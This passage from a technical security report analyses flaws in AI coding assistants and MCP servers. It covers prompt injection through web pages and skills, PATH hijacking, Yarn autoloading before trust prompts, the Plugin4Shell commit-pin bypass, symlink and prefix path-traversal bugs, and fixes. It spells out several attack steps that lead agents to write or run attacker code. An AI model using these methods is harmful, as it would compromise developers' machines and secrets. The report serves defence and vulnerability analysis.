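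### Prompt injection as the trigger

The PraisonAI advisory also describes an attack through a connected assistant such as Claude Code or Cursor. A user asks the model to summarise a web page, and the page contains instructions for the model to create the malicious rule.

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-44192* describes the same kind of trigger in an MCP server for Ansible, a system for configuring servers automatically. The MCP server comes with an extension for Visual Studio Code. According to Red Hat, planted text could manipulate the model into making the MCP server write files to any folder the user could write to. The files could then run commands when the user built an execution environment, the container image in which Ansible runs.

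Besides the usual conditions for prompt injection, this attack requires the developer to start a build, perhaps days after the tool call and with no reason to connect the two. Red Hat does not report how often a model followed the planted text. In an audit cited by He and colleagues, Radosevich and Halloran got Claude 3.7 and Llama 3.3 to run malicious code through standard MCP servers. Those models are now old, so the audit shows that the trigger can work but not how often it would work on a current model.

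Red Hat rates the flaw as moderate, with a preliminary score of 6.6. Part of the gap between this and PraisonAI's 9.4 exists because the two scores use different versions of the scale, and PraisonAI's server also accepted unauthenticated HTTP requests. But Red Hat rates the effect on integrity as low, which is hard to reconcile with its warning that the flaw could lead to full system compromise.

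Red Hat's entry lists no fixed version or workaround. Red Hat distributes the extension through the Visual Studio Code marketplace, not in the packages for its automation platform, so an administrator who checks only those packages will not find it. Developers should keep the extension up to date. They should also inspect a build's input files before starting it, especially if the assistant has recently read text from strangers.

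## Programs and plugin versions looked up by name

A coding assistant can run the wrong code even when every path stays inside its folder, because it doesn't look up everything by path. It may have the operating system find a program called `yarn`, or have git find the commit with a certain hash, and then use whatever they return.

A containment check doesn't catch a wrong plugin version. Suppose git puts the wrong version of Ana's `formatter` plugin in her plugin cache. The files are in the correct folder under the correct names, but their contents are wrong. To catch this, the program has to compare the identity of the plugin it found with the identity of the one it requested. As in path traversal, the underlying mistake is relying on the request without verifying the result.

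### How a program name becomes a file

When one program launches another by a bare name, the system searches the folders listed in the PATH environment variable, in order, and runs the first program it finds with that name. If Ana's PATH is `/home/ana/bin:/usr/local/bin:/usr/bin` and Claude Code launches `yarn`, a file called `/home/ana/bin/yarn` will run even if the real Yarn is in `/usr/bin`. On Windows, some ways of starting a program also search the current working directory, which for a coding assistant is often a repository the developer has just cloned.

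An attacker's copy of the program runs if it is in an earlier folder on the list than Ana's real one, or in any folder on the list if she doesn't have the real one. MITRE lists this weakness as an untrusted search path (CWE-426) when an attacker can influence the list itself, and as CWE-427 when an attacker controls one of the folders on it.

### What Project Pitfall found

In *Project Pitfall*, Stiv Kupchik (2026), a researcher at the security company Lumia Security, looked for programs that coding assistants try to launch without first checking that they exist. He kept a folder on his Windows machine to see which AI applications would run a program from it. The table shows what he found, including two Microsoft editors that can host an assistant.

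| Tool | Names it tried to launch or load |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | `gh`, `bun`, `yarn`, `deno`, `pnpm` |
| Cursor | `amp`, `agent`, `conda`, `hatch` |
| Google Antigravity | `poetry`, `pyenv`, `pipenv`, `hatch` |
| Visual Studio Code | `poetry`, `pipenv`, `conda`, `pyenv`, `mamba`, `micromamba` |
| Visual Studio | `odr`, `analyze.dll` |

Most of these are package managers and tools for setting up Python environments. An editor may run one just to find out what a project uses. Kupchik traced the `hatch` launches to the Python extension for Visual Studio Code, which gained support for the Hatch environment manager in 2024 and ran `hatch` to check whether a project used it. Cursor and Antigravity are both derived from Visual Studio Code and probably inherited this behaviour.

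In May 2026 the developers of Visual Studio Code's Python tools changed the check to read the project's configuration files instead, and Kupchik no longer sees the launch. He doesn't know whether his report prompted the change. The new check is better because reading a configuration file doesn't run anything, even though the file can contain false information.

The model can also supply program names. Claude Code kept trying `python3` on Kupchik's machine until he saved an instruction telling it to use `python`. Vendors can't list in advance every command a model might try, so they can't review these names the way they can review the fixed list of programs an editor launches.

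### Whether the attack crosses a security boundary

Anthropic closed Kupchik's report as a duplicate in March 2026, on the day he sent it. This suggests that someone else had already reported the behaviour, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic considers it a flaw. Microsoft and Cursor closed his reports as informative in April. His timeline lists no report to Google, although his results include Google's Antigravity.

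On a machine with one user, the vendors' position is reasonable. An attacker needs write access to one of Ana's PATH folders to plant a fake `deno` there. Someone with that access can usually edit `~/.zshrc` or run a program directly, so the assistant gives them no additional access.

Kupchik's strongest counterexample is a server that several employees share. If the server has a common tools folder on everyone's PATH, an attacker who has taken over one account can plant a program there and wait for a colleague's assistant to run it. The attack then spreads from one user's account to another's, and the attacker gains more if the colleague is an administrator. The folder's permissions are at least as much to blame as the assistant, since any program that tries to run a missing command would have the same effect. But an assistant that tries the same missing names every time it starts makes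 the attack more reliable.

He also points out that an attacker could use the planted program to keep access to a machine. Assistants start so many legitimate processes that monitoring software may not flag one more. Keeping access this way does not cross a security boundary, however.

Kupchik's most serious scenario begins with prompt injection. Planted text could lead the model to write a program into a PATH folder, or a malicious skill could instruct it to add the skill's own scripts folder to PATH. He reports no test of this attack. PATH is only one of the targets available to an attacker who can make the model write outside the project. Another is a shell start-up file, as in Wiz's GhostApproval tests. PATH may be an easier target, though, because a new file called `deno` would not be on a tool's list of sensitive files that need approval to change. Kupchik also argues that users are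 much more likely to approve a change to PATH than to approve running a program, which is plausible, but he gives no figures.

The behaviour is worth fixing even if the vendors are right that it isn't a vulnerability. An assistant could look for its helper programs only in folders that other users can't write to, and launch them by absolute path. Kupchik recommends limiting assistants to a known set of programs and restricting their ability to change environment variables. He also suggests blocking programs in folders that the user can write to, but that would be difficult for many developers, whose version managers install tools in the home folder.

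### Yarn plugins that ran before the trust prompt

An assistant can find the right program and still run an attacker's code. This happened in CVE-2025-59828, a flaw in how Claude Code used Yarn, a JavaScript package manager.

The command `yarn --version` prints a version number, but Yarn also reads the configuration files of the project it is running in. These files can list plugins for Yarn to load (a separate system from Claude Code's plugins), and the `yarnPath` setting can make Yarn run a different copy of itself. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-59828* (2025), this code could run before the developer had accepted the risks in Claude Code's trust dialog. Cloning a hostile repository and starting Claude Code in it would have been enough. Launching Yarn by its absolute path would not have helped, since the genuine Yarn loaded the hostile code.

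All versions of Claude Code before 1.0.39 are vulnerable. Stack.watch's *Claude Code &lt;1.0.39* (2025) reproduces the original description, which limited the flaw to Yarn 2.0 and later and stated that users of the older Yarn Classic were unaffected. The revised advisory in CIRCL's *GHSA-2JJV-QF24-VFM4* (2025), last updated on 22 December 2025, omits both statements and adds `yarnPath`, so Yarn Classic users can't rely on the original assurance.

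MITRE's *Claude Code Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution via Plugin Autoloading* (2025) classifies the flaw as the inclusion of functionality from an untrusted source and as missing authorisation. The second label fits particularly well, because Ana might have allowed the same code to run after she had trusted the folder. GitLab rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10. Like HiddenLayer's score for Windsurf, this seems too high, because the developer first has to open the attacker's folder.

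Anthropic later fixed other flaws in the same stage of start-up. The Hacker News' *Claude Code Flaws Allow Remote Code Execution and API Key Exfiltration* (2026) describes these flaws, which the security company Check Point found. In one, CVE-2025-59536, a repository's settings could approve MCP servers that the repository itself defined, so the servers' commands ran without the developer's agreement. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.111.

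CVE-2026-21852 let a repository change the address where Claude Code sent its model requests, without running any code. Claude Code sent some of these requests before showing the trust prompt, and they could include the developer's API key, the secret that identifies their account. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.0.65.

An assistant would avoid all three flaws if it didn't apply a folder's settings or run helper programs inside it until the developer trusted the folder. If Claude Code needs Yarn's version before then, it can run the command from an empty folder, or read the project's files as data, as Visual Studio Code now does for Hatch.

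### How Plugin4Shell got past a commit pin

Assistants also failed to verify the result when they chose a plugin's version. Git identifies each commit, a saved snapshot of a repository, by a 40-character hash of its contents and history, so changing a file produces a different hash. A branch is a name that the repository's owner can move from one commit to another.

If a marketplace entry doesn't specify a commit, anyone who reinstalls the plugin gets whatever is on the default branch at that moment. A single malicious commit then reaches everyone who installs afterwards (Red Hat, 2026). A marketplace entry can include a commit hash, so Red Hat's description of plugin updates as having no version pinning is too broad. Including the hash is called commit pinning, or SHA pinning after the algorithm that produces the hash. It lets someone review the plugin once and expect every later install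 to contain the same files.

AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, describes a way to bypass commit pinning in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. AIR, also known as Air Security, sells tools for vetting agent plugins. Its researchers found that all four assistants requested the pinned commit from git but never checked that they had received it.

Suppose a marketplace pins Ana's `formatter` plugin to a commit that a reviewer has approved. In Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, the attack works as follows:

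1. An attacker who controls the plugin's repository creates a branch containing different code and gives it the full 40-character hash of the approved commit as its name.
2. The attacker makes this the repository's default branch. When the assistant clones the repository, git creates a local branch for the default branch, so Ana's machine now has a branch with that name.
3. The assistant runs `git checkout` with the pinned hash. The text matches both a commit and a branch, and git uses the branch.
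4. Git puts the attacker's files in the plugin folder. The assistant doesn't check which commit they came from and reports a successful install at the pinned commit.

The marketplace entry is correct throughout, and a reviewer who rechecks the approved commit will find the same harmless code. The attacker doesn't need access to the marketplace or to Ana's machine.

Gemini CLI had a different version of the flaw. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool fetched the correct commit and then checked out `FETCH_HEAD`, the name git uses for whatever it has just fetched. If the repository's default branch was also called `FETCH_HEAD`, git used that branch instead, so the attacker didn't need a branch name that looked like a hash.

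The digest check for zip archives doesn't have this weakness, because Claude Code calculates the digest from the downloaded file. For the commit hash, it checked only that the git command had succeeded.

### Why the attack needs no click

The flaw also affects people who installed a plugin before it became malicious. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* quotes AIR's explanation that background updates run the same `git checkout` again. These updates are on by default in Claude Code and Codex.

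For example, Ana may have installed a harmless version of `formatter` months ago. The plugin's author submits an ordinary update, and the marketplace approves it and changes the pin to the new commit. The author then names a branch after that commit. When Ana's assistant updates the plugin in the background, it fetches the author's malicious code from that branch, and the code can run the next time the assistant loads its plugins.

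AIR calls this a zero-click attack because Ana doesn't have to approve or open anything. The attacker has to wait for the marketplace to change the pin, but can usually prompt the change by submitting a useful update.

The attacker may be the plugin's original author or someone who has taken over its repository. AIR cites its own earlier research as evidence for both routes. It published a malicious skill that reached more than 26,000 agents, and it found 925 skills in use whose repositories had been hijacked, affecting 134,000 agents. Help Net Security quotes AIR's conclusion that the chain is "proven end to end".

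That conclusion goes further than the evidence. AIR had working exploits against all four assistants, and its earlier work shows that attackers can gain control of plugins that people already use. But these are separate results, and neither is a known use of the branch trick against real users. AIR's claim to have found the first supply-chain vulnerability in the AI agent ecosystem is also doubtful, since the flaws in Microsoft's APM had already shown how a plugin package could attack the machine that installed it.

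### GitHub's reply and the available fixes

GitHub replied that its platform blocks branches and tags whose names imitate commit hashes, according to ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. AIR confirms that GitHub rejects such branch names, but says Copilot also supports repositories on other hosts. Bitbucket allows these names, as do servers that companies run themselves.

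AIR has the better argument about Copilot. GitHub's rule protects plugins hosted on GitHub, but the promise to install a particular commit comes from Copilot. According to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), GitHub's documentation describes pinned installs as immune to branch moves because they are pinned. That was wrong for plugins on other hosts.

Still, the rule makes the attack much less widespread than AIR's headline of "millions of agents affected" suggests. That number seems to count everyone who uses the four assistants. The version of the attack in Claude Code, Codex and Copilot threatens only users who have a pinned plugin from a host that accepts such names, and there could be far fewer of those users.

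The table gives the position on 27 September 2026, when Digital Matters compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages.

| Assistant | Fixed version | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR; the release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | The changelog lists "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts"; AIR verified the fix on 12 August |
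| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No changelog entry about checking the commit |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google told AIR on 4 August that it had deprecated the program |

Digital Matters also found no CVE identifier or vendor advisory for the flaw. Many vulnerability scanners match installed versions against published identifiers, so a company that relies on one could miss the flaw. An administrator who reads Claude Code's release notes would not have learned about it either. For now, administrators have to check the version numbers themselves.

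Copilot users can avoid the known attack by installing pinned plugins only from GitHub. A marketplace could impose the same restriction, but AIR notes that this would exclude hosts the assistants officially support. The restriction also wouldn't help Gemini CLI users, because GitHub's rule covers only names that look like hashes, and `FETCH_HEAD` doesn't look like one.

Google advises Gemini CLI users to move to Antigravity. According to Help Net Security, Antigravity lacks the pinning system that the attack relies on. Moving therefore avoids this flaw, but unless Antigravity locks plugin versions in some other way, its users get whatever the plugin's source currently provides.

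### Checking the commit after checkout

The missing check is short. After git has placed the files in a temporary folder, the assistant should ask which commit is now at `HEAD`, git's name for the version it has checked out, and compare the full hash with the pin:

```text
expected = full commit hash in the marketplace entry
check out expected
actual = full hash of the commit at HEAD
if actual is not expected: delete the folder and stop
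```

The assistant must take the second value from `HEAD`. If it looked up the pinned hash again, git could return the approved commit even though the files came from the attacker's branch. The comparison works for both versions of the flaw because it doesn't depend on how the wrong files got there. It should run before the assistant loads any component or replaces the old version of the plugin, and must run on every update as well as the first install.

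The assistant has to perform the check because git resolves the name on the developer's machine, after the marketplace has supplied the entry. A marketplace can reduce the risk by restricting hosts, or avoid git by distributing archives with digests.

A matching hash, like an archive's digest, doesn't show that the files are safe, and it doesn't cover anything that a hook or MCP server downloads later. Updating the assistant may not replace a plugin that an attacker has already swapped. A developer who used an affected version with pinned plugins from outside GitHub should therefore update first, then remove and reinstall those plugins.

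## Resolving a path before checking it

One file can have several paths, and two similar paths can lead to different folders. A containment check, which tests whether a path lies inside a given root folder, must therefore canonicalise the path first. This means converting it to a single absolute path by resolving every `.` and `..` segment and every symbolic link.

### Six paths and four checks

Suppose the MCP server in Ana's `formatter` plugin may read files only in her project, `/home/ana/shop`. The server joins each path it receives to that folder with Python's `os.path.join`, which keeps any ".." steps and discards the folder if the second part is absolute. Its developer could then check the path in one of four ways:

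- Search the received path for ".." and refuse it if the dots are there.
- Compare prefixes, accepting the joined path if its text begins with the text of the root.
- Normalise the joined text by working out the dots without looking at the disk, then compare it with the root one folder name at a time.
- Resolve the real path by having the operating system follow every link, then compare it with the root one folder name at a time.

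In the table, `docs` is a symbolic link to `/home/ana/notes`. The drive path is for a Windows machine where the root is `C:\Users\ana\shop`. The last path is for a Mac where the root is `/Users/ana/shop` and the file system ignores letter case.

| Path received | Leads | Search for ".." | Compare prefixes | Normalise the text | Resolve the real path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `../notes/clients.md` | Outside | Refuses | Accepts (wrong) | Refuses | Refuses |
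| `/etc/hosts` | Outside | Accepts (wrong) | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| `/home/ana/shop-private/keys.txt` | Outside | Accepts (wrong) | Accepts (wrong) | Refuses | Refuses |
| `docs/clients.md` | Outside | Accepts (wrong) | Accepts (wrong) | Accepts (wrong) | Refuses |
| `D:/keys.txt` | Outside | Accepts (wrong) | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| `/Users/ana/SHOP/team.json` | Inside | Accepts | Refuses (wrong) | Refuses (wrong) | Depends on the function |

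Only resolving the real path blocks every path that leads outside the allowed directory. Searching the path for `..` is the least effective check, and it also rejects harmless names such as `draft..old.md`.

In *Traversal-resistant file APIs* (2025), Damien Neil of the Go programming language project describes several Windows special cases besides drive letters. The path `\foo`, which has no drive letter, starts at the top of the current drive, but Go's test for absolute paths returns false for it. A program that tries to create a file called `CONOUT$` writes to the console instead. Go's `filepath.IsLocal` function rejects absolute paths, empty paths, paths that climb out of their folder and, on Windows, reserved names such as `COM1`. But it examines only the text of a path, so it accepts `docs/clients.md` without checking where that path leads on disk.

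The letter-case mistake in the table is harmless because it only makes the check refuse a file that Ana is allowed to read. The obvious repair, converting both paths to lower case before comparing them, is dangerous. On most Linux file systems `/home/ana/SHOP` and `/home/ana/shop` are different folders, and the repaired check would accept both. Resolving the path doesn't always correct the letter case, because some functions, including Node's ordinary `realpath`, leave it as written. It is more reliable to start at the target, go up one folder at a time and use the operating system to check whether each one is the same folder as the root.

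### Prefix checks in two Anthropic products

The sibling folder example in the table is based on real flaws. Anthropic's Filesystem server is a reference MCP server that lets a model read and write files in folders the developer lists at launch. *EscapeRoute*, by Beber, a researcher at the security company Cymulate, reproduces the server's path check. The server resolved the dot segments in the requested path, then used JavaScript's `startsWith` to check whether the resulting string began with the path of an allowed folder.

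Beber allowed the server to use `/private/tmp/allow_dir` and asked Claude to list `/private/tmp/allow_dir_sensitive_credentials`. The second path begins with the first, so the server listed the folder even though it was next to the allowed one, not inside it. Reading and writing worked the same way. This flaw is CVE-2025-53110.

In one test, Claude had already used the folder when it noticed that the folder was not on the server's list of allowed folders and said this might be a security vulnerability.

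Beber then looked for the same mistake in Claude Code. The program is not open source, so he used a tool to make its JavaScript readable and asked Claude questions about the result. According to Beber, in *InversePrompt*, Claude Code decided whether a file was in its working directory with this test, in which he has replaced the shortened names:

```text
path.resolve(filePath).startsWith(path.resolve(originalCwd))
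```

`path.resolve` resolves the `.` and `..` segments in a path but does not follow symbolic links, and `startsWith` compares characters, not folder names. Claude Code running in `/home/ana/shop` could read files in `/home/ana/shop-private` without asking the user, because the second path begins with the same characters as the first. Anthropic fixed this flaw, CVE-2025-54794, in version 0.2.111.

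According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025), an attacker had to get untrusted text into Claude Code's context, and also had to find or create a folder with a matching prefix. Many developers meet the folder condition by accident because they keep copies such as `shop-old` or `shop-backup` next to a project. But the flaw did not let anyone list `/home/ana`, so an outside attacker would have had to guess the folder's name.

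INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a score of 7.7 on the current severity scale and 9.1 on the older one. The lower score seems more accurate. The 9.1 is based on the attack being simple and needing no action from the user, which is hard to reconcile with the two conditions. Few people are still exposed, because Anthropic has since forced users of versions before 1.0.24 to update.

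Beber concludes that a flaw in one product is a good reason to test related products. He suggests that the same developers may have written both checks, but offers no evidence for this. The mistake is common enough that two teams could have made it separately. In the MCP servers that Huang and colleagues analysed, faulty checks outnumbered missing ones.

Adding a slash to the end of the root before comparing would have stopped both attacks, since `/home/ana/shop-private` doesn't begin with `/home/ana/shop/`. Comparing whole folder names is safer because it doesn't depend on someone remembering the slash. It also handles a root such as `/`, where adding another slash would make the check reject every path.

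### A link check with a faulty fallback

The Filesystem server also checked symbolic links, but it had to allow for files that didn't exist yet. A program can't resolve the real path of a file it is about to create, so the server fell back to checking the folder that would hold the file. In simplified form, the code that Beber reproduces did this:

```text
try:
    real = real path of requested
    if real is outside the allowed folders: raise "access denied"
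    return real
on any error:
    parent = real path of the folder that holds requested
    if parent is outside the allowed folders: refuse
    return requested
```

Suppose Ana's project contains a link called `style.json` that points to `/home/ana/notes/clients.md`. The server resolves the link, finds that the target is outside the project and raises an "access denied" error. That error triggers a fallback meant only for missing files. The fallback checks the folder that holds `style.json`, which is Ana's project, so it accepts the path and returns it unresolved. The server then opens the link and reads the client notes. This flaw is CVE-2025-53109.

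The code did stop some links. For `docs/clients.md`, the `docs` folder is itself a link to `/home/ana/notes`, and the fallback refused that real path. A developer who tested only this case would have concluded that the link check worked.

Beber used the flaw to read `/etc/sudoers`, which controls who may run commands as an administrator. In that demonstration, Claude had to run with a privileged user's rights, while the attacker had an ordinary account on the same machine. An attacker with no account could instead put a link in a repository.

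He also got code to run by creating a link to a file in the folder where macOS keeps launch agents, which are settings files for programs that start at login. Claude wrote through the link, creating a launch agent that opened the Calculator app at the next login.

The launch agent attack relies on a second gap in the same code. If the link's target doesn't exist yet, resolving it fails with a "no such file" error, so the server would have used the fallback even if its developers had handled "access denied" separately. Writing to the unresolved path then creates the target outside the project. An attacker could get past the check in Cursor the same way, by pointing a link at a missing file (CVE-2026-50549).

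Beber reported both Filesystem flaws on 30 March 2025, and Anthropic released the fixes on 1 July. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) and OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) list different fixed versions for the link flaw under the server's older numbering, one giving 0.6.3 and the other 0.6.4. Both recommend version 2025.7.1, which GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) says also fixes the prefix flaw.

### A check for existing and new files

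The routine below avoids these mistakes. It handles any existing file or folder, and a new file in a folder that already exists.

```text
function locate(root, requested):
    real_root = real path of root
    joined = requested joined to real_root

    look up joined without following a link at its end

    if something is there, even a broken link:
        target = real path of joined
    else if the error is "does not exist":
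        name = last component of joined
        if name is empty, "." or "..": refuse
        target = real path of joined's parent folder, plus name
    else:
        refuse

    if any step above failed: refuse
    if the folder names in target do not begin with
       all of the folder names in real_root: refuse
    return target
```

The routine resolves the root as well as the requested path. On a Mac, `/tmp` is a link to `/private/tmp`, so a check that resolved only the requested path would refuse every file under a root written as `/tmp/work`.

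The lookup in the middle uses a function such as `lstat`, which distinguishes a missing file from a broken link. If `style.json` is a link to a file that doesn't exist, `lstat` finds the link, resolving its real path fails, and the routine rejects the path. If nothing is named `style.json`, the routine resolves the parent folder and adds the name. For `docs/new.md`, the parent resolves to `/home/ana/notes`, so the routine rejects that path too.

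Library functions handle missing files differently, so the developer has to check what each one does. Node's `realpath` fails if the file doesn't exist, while Python's `os.path.realpath` returns a path unless it is called with `strict=True`.

The caller must open `target` and never use `requested` again. He and colleagues, who studied the missing repository check in Anthropic's Git server, also concluded that a check must use the same form of the path as the tool will. With `docs/../guide.md`, for example, a program that resolves `..` as text would approve `guide.md` inside the project, but Linux would follow the `docs` link first and open `/home/ana/guide.md`. According to Neil, Windows resolves `..` before it looks at the disk, so the same path can name different files on the two systems.

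The program must also finish any decoding before it checks the path. A web address can represent ".." as `%2e%2e`, so a program that checks the path before decoding it will miss the dots.

A tool that has to create several levels of folders should create and check them one at a time. A tool that deletes or moves files should refuse the root itself, which the routine accepts, so that a path of "." can't delete the whole project. If the tool is meant to delete a link rather than the file it points to, it should resolve only the parent folder.

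### When the path changes after the check

Even a correct check describes the disk only at the moment when it runs. Suppose `drafts` is an ordinary folder in Ana's project:

1. The server resolves `drafts/clients.md`, finds that it is inside the project and accepts it.
2. Another process renames `drafts` and puts a link to `/home/ana/notes` in its place.
3. The server opens the path it has just accepted, and the operating system follows the new link.

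An attacker can add a link to a path after the server checks it but before the file is opened, which is called a time-of-check to time-of-use race. Returning the resolved path doesn't prevent this attack because the path contained no links when the server checked it. Checking again just before opening the file leaves less time for the change but doesn't rule it out.

An attacker can also move a folder while the operating system is following a path. A path that enters `a/b/c` and then goes up two levels should arrive at `a`. But if the attacker moves `c` into `a` after the system has entered `c`, going up two levels leads to the folder above `a`. Neil describes an attack of this kind.

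For many coding assistants, the race adds little to what an attacker can already do. The attacker's process usually runs under Ana's account, and if nothing restricts it, it can read her notes directly. The race matters when that process has fewer rights than the program doing the check. In CVE-2026-39861, for example, a sandboxed command created a link and an unsandboxed part of Claude Code wrote through it. Shared folders and containers can create the same difference in rights.

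An approval prompt makes the attack easier to time, because the assistant can wait minutes for Ana's answer between checking the path and opening the file.

### Opening files from a folder handle

Operating systems let a program check a path and open the file in one step. The program opens the root folder once and keeps the handle, a reference to the folder that stays valid even if someone renames it. It then asks the system to open files relative to that handle.

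A handle alone doesn't keep a path inside the folder. Linux's basic call for this purpose, `openat`, ignores the handle if the path is absolute and follows ".." and links out of the folder. The newer `openat2` accepts rules about how the system may follow the path. With the rule `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, the open fails if any step leads outside the folder, according to the Linux manual's *openat2(2)*. In outline, Ana's server would do this:

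```text
at start-up:
    root = open the folder /home/ana/shop

for each request:
    file = openat2(root, requested,
                   RESOLVE_BENEATH and RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS)
    if this fails: refuse
    read from file
```

The system checks the path while following it, so there is no separate check for an attacker to race against. If someone replaces `drafts` with a link to `/home/ana/notes` before the system reaches it, the system detects the link and does not follow it out of the project. If the system can't confirm that a ".." step stayed inside, perhaps because someone moved a folder at that moment, it returns an error and the program may try again. A server should limit the number of attempts.

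The rule applies to every step, so it also rejects a path that leaves the folder and comes back. Python's archive filter accepted such a path in CVE-2026-19672 because it checked only the final location.

`RESOLVE_BENEATH` allows relative links that stay inside the root but refuses every absolute link, even one that points back into the project. A server that doesn't need links can refuse them all with `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS`. The older `O_NOFOLLOW` option refuses a link only at the end of the path, so it would have let `docs/clients.md` through. The second rule in the outline refuses magic links, which are link-like entries in places such as `/proc`. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` already refuses them, but the Linux manual warns that this could change.

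The call needs Linux 5.6 or later. The standard C library on most Linux systems has no function for it, so programs have to make the system call directly. FreeBSD has had an equivalent since version 13. It replaced an earlier option that was effectively insecure because of a bug in this same check.

Go's standard library has offered the same protection since version 1.24 through the `os.Root` type. A program opens a root and then creates, reads or deletes files through it, and Go returns an error if a path or link would lead outside. On Unix systems, `os.Root` uses the `openat` family of calls. Neil advises developers to consider `os.Root` wherever a program joins a fixed folder to a file name from elsewhere, as the flawed code in APM, OpenClaw and PraisonAI does. Programs that let users save a file anywhere shouldn't use it.

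The Rust library cap-std works similarly, with a `Dir` type that holds an open folder. One commenter in *Traversal-resistant file APIs*, a forum thread about Neil's article, calls cap-std the most popular of several such libraries.

The protection depends on the platform. The Go entries in the table come from Neil and from comments in the source code of Go (2024).

| Interface | If a link changes during the open | Other limits |
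|---|---|---|
| `openat2` with `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | The open can't leave the root | Linux only |
| `os.Root` on Unix systems | The open can't leave the root | Changing a file's permissions, owner or times still has a small race |
| `os.Root` on Windows | The open can't leave the root | Refuses reserved device names; no one can rename the root folder while it is open |
| `os.Root` in a Go program compiled to JavaScript | The open can leave the root | Relies on Node's file functions |
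| `os.Root` in a WebAssembly program using WASI | Depends on the WASI implementation | Some implementations don't fully confine file access |

The JavaScript row matters most for coding assistants. Node's file functions do not include the `openat` family, so programs that run on Node can't use Go's approach. This includes MCP servers written in TypeScript, and a better check in the same language won't solve the problem. Developers could call `openat2` through a native add-on, or pass file operations to a small helper program written in Go or Rust. If neither is practical, the `locate` routine still stops every fixed path in the table, and a sandbox can limit what an attacker who wins the race can reach.

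`os.Root` confines only the operations that go through it. Its function for creating symbolic links doesn't check where a new link points, so a tool that lets a model create links could put one in the project that points to `/home/ana/notes`. `os.Root` wouldn't follow that link, but another program might.

### What hard links and mounts still allow

Resolving a path doesn't expose a hard link, because a hard link doesn't point to another path. If `style.json` is a hard link to Ana's client notes, its real path is still `/home/ana/shop/style.json`. Neither `RESOLVE_BENEATH` nor `os.Root` blocks it, because the path never leaves the folder.

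Attackers have fewer chances to use hard links than symbolic links. Git doesn't store hard links, so a cloned repository can't contain one. A tar archive can, but the unpacking program has to create the link on Ana's machine, and both names must be on the same file system. Someone who can run commands on her machine can create a hard link directly, although Linux systems commonly prevent users from making hard links to files they can't write to.

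A program can refuse files that have more than one hard link (that is, more than one name), as one of APM's functions did. This is reasonable for a plugin folder but would cause trouble in a JavaScript project, since the package manager pnpm normally uses hard links to share one copy of a package between projects.

Mounts are another exception. A bind mount makes a folder appear at a second path, and developers often use one to give a container access to a project. If an administrator has mounted `/home/ana/notes` at `/home/ana/shop/reference`, every check in the table and `os.Root` accept files there. Neil explains that `os.Root` defends against things that ordinary users can create, such as symbolic links, and that creating a bind mount requires administrator rights.

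Stopping there is sensible, since whoever set up the mount probably wanted the files to be available. On Linux, a program that needs a stricter rule can pass `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` to `openat2`, which then refuses any path that crosses into another mount.

A path inside the root can also lead to something other than an ordinary file. Reading `/dev/urandom`, a device that produces endless random data, can use up a program's memory. `os.Root` doesn't block device files, so a file tool should confirm that it has opened an ordinary file and limit how much it reads.

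### How one unsafe join spread across GitHub

In *Eradicating the Unseen*, Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues (2025) trace one path traversal flaw through open-source projects on GitHub. The faulty code, a short Node web server, joins its working folder to the path in a web request and returns whatever file is there, without checking that the joined path is still inside the folder.

The oldest copy found is in a snippet shared on GitHub in 2010. A developer commented in 2012 that the code was vulnerable. Another raised the same concern in 2014, but someone tested the code and declared it safe, and the argument happened again in 2018. By then the code had also appeared in Stack Overflow answers, several programming courses and Mozilla's developer documentation, which carried it until 2022.

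Akhoundali and colleagues think the tests misled people. Web browsers and the command-line program curl normally remove ".." steps from an address before sending it. A developer who typed an attack into either one would have sent a harmless request and seen the server refuse it. An attacker can use a program that sends the dots unchanged, such as curl with the `--path-as-is` option.

To see how far the code had spread, Akhoundali and colleagues collected 40,546 projects that contained its main keywords. A code scanner flagged 8,397 samples as vulnerable, and 4,489 of those ran without manual help. Each ran in a container with a file of random text outside the folder the server was meant to share. The attack counted as successful only if the server returned that text, which happened in 1,756 cases.

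This is strong evidence that those 1,756 servers had the flaw. The true number is probably higher, because GitHub limits how many search results a program can retrieve and some projects failed to run automatically. When Akhoundali and colleagues manually started 30 popular projects that had failed, nine were vulnerable. But the figure doesn't show how many of the servers were on the internet, and some maintainers replied that they used the code only for development or testing.

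Of the 464 projects that received full details of the vulnerability, 63 (14%) fixed it. Akhoundali and colleagues privately contacted 31 very popular projects, and 13 of those fixed it.

OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the patches to a fixed design that refuses any request containing "..". A rejected alternative was to compare the requested path with its normalised form, but on Windows, Node changes the slashes when it normalises a path, so ordinary requests would have failed. Identifying the folder that each server was meant to share would have made the patches longer and harder for a stranger to review. Most of the patches that passed their tests added five lines.

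Searching for ".." is a fair choice for these servers, even though it did badly in the table. They used Node's `path.join`, which never discards the root folder, so an attacker needed ".." to get out of it. The search still misses symbolic links, but usually only the site's developer can put one in the shared folder. A coding assistant shouldn't copy this patch, because the repository's author may have put links in it.

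Akhoundali and colleagues also tested whether chatbots would write code with the same flaw. They asked each chatbot or chatbot mode ten times for a simple file server that used no outside libraries, then attacked the resulting code.

| Request | Vulnerable answers out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Write a file server | 76 (95%) |
| Make that server secure, in the same conversation | 42 (52.5%) |
| Write a secure file server | 56 (70%) |

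Asking for secure code helped, but more than half of the answers were still vulnerable. Asking in a follow-up worked better than mentioning security at the start. GPT-3.5 and one mode of Microsoft's Copilot never produced a safe server.

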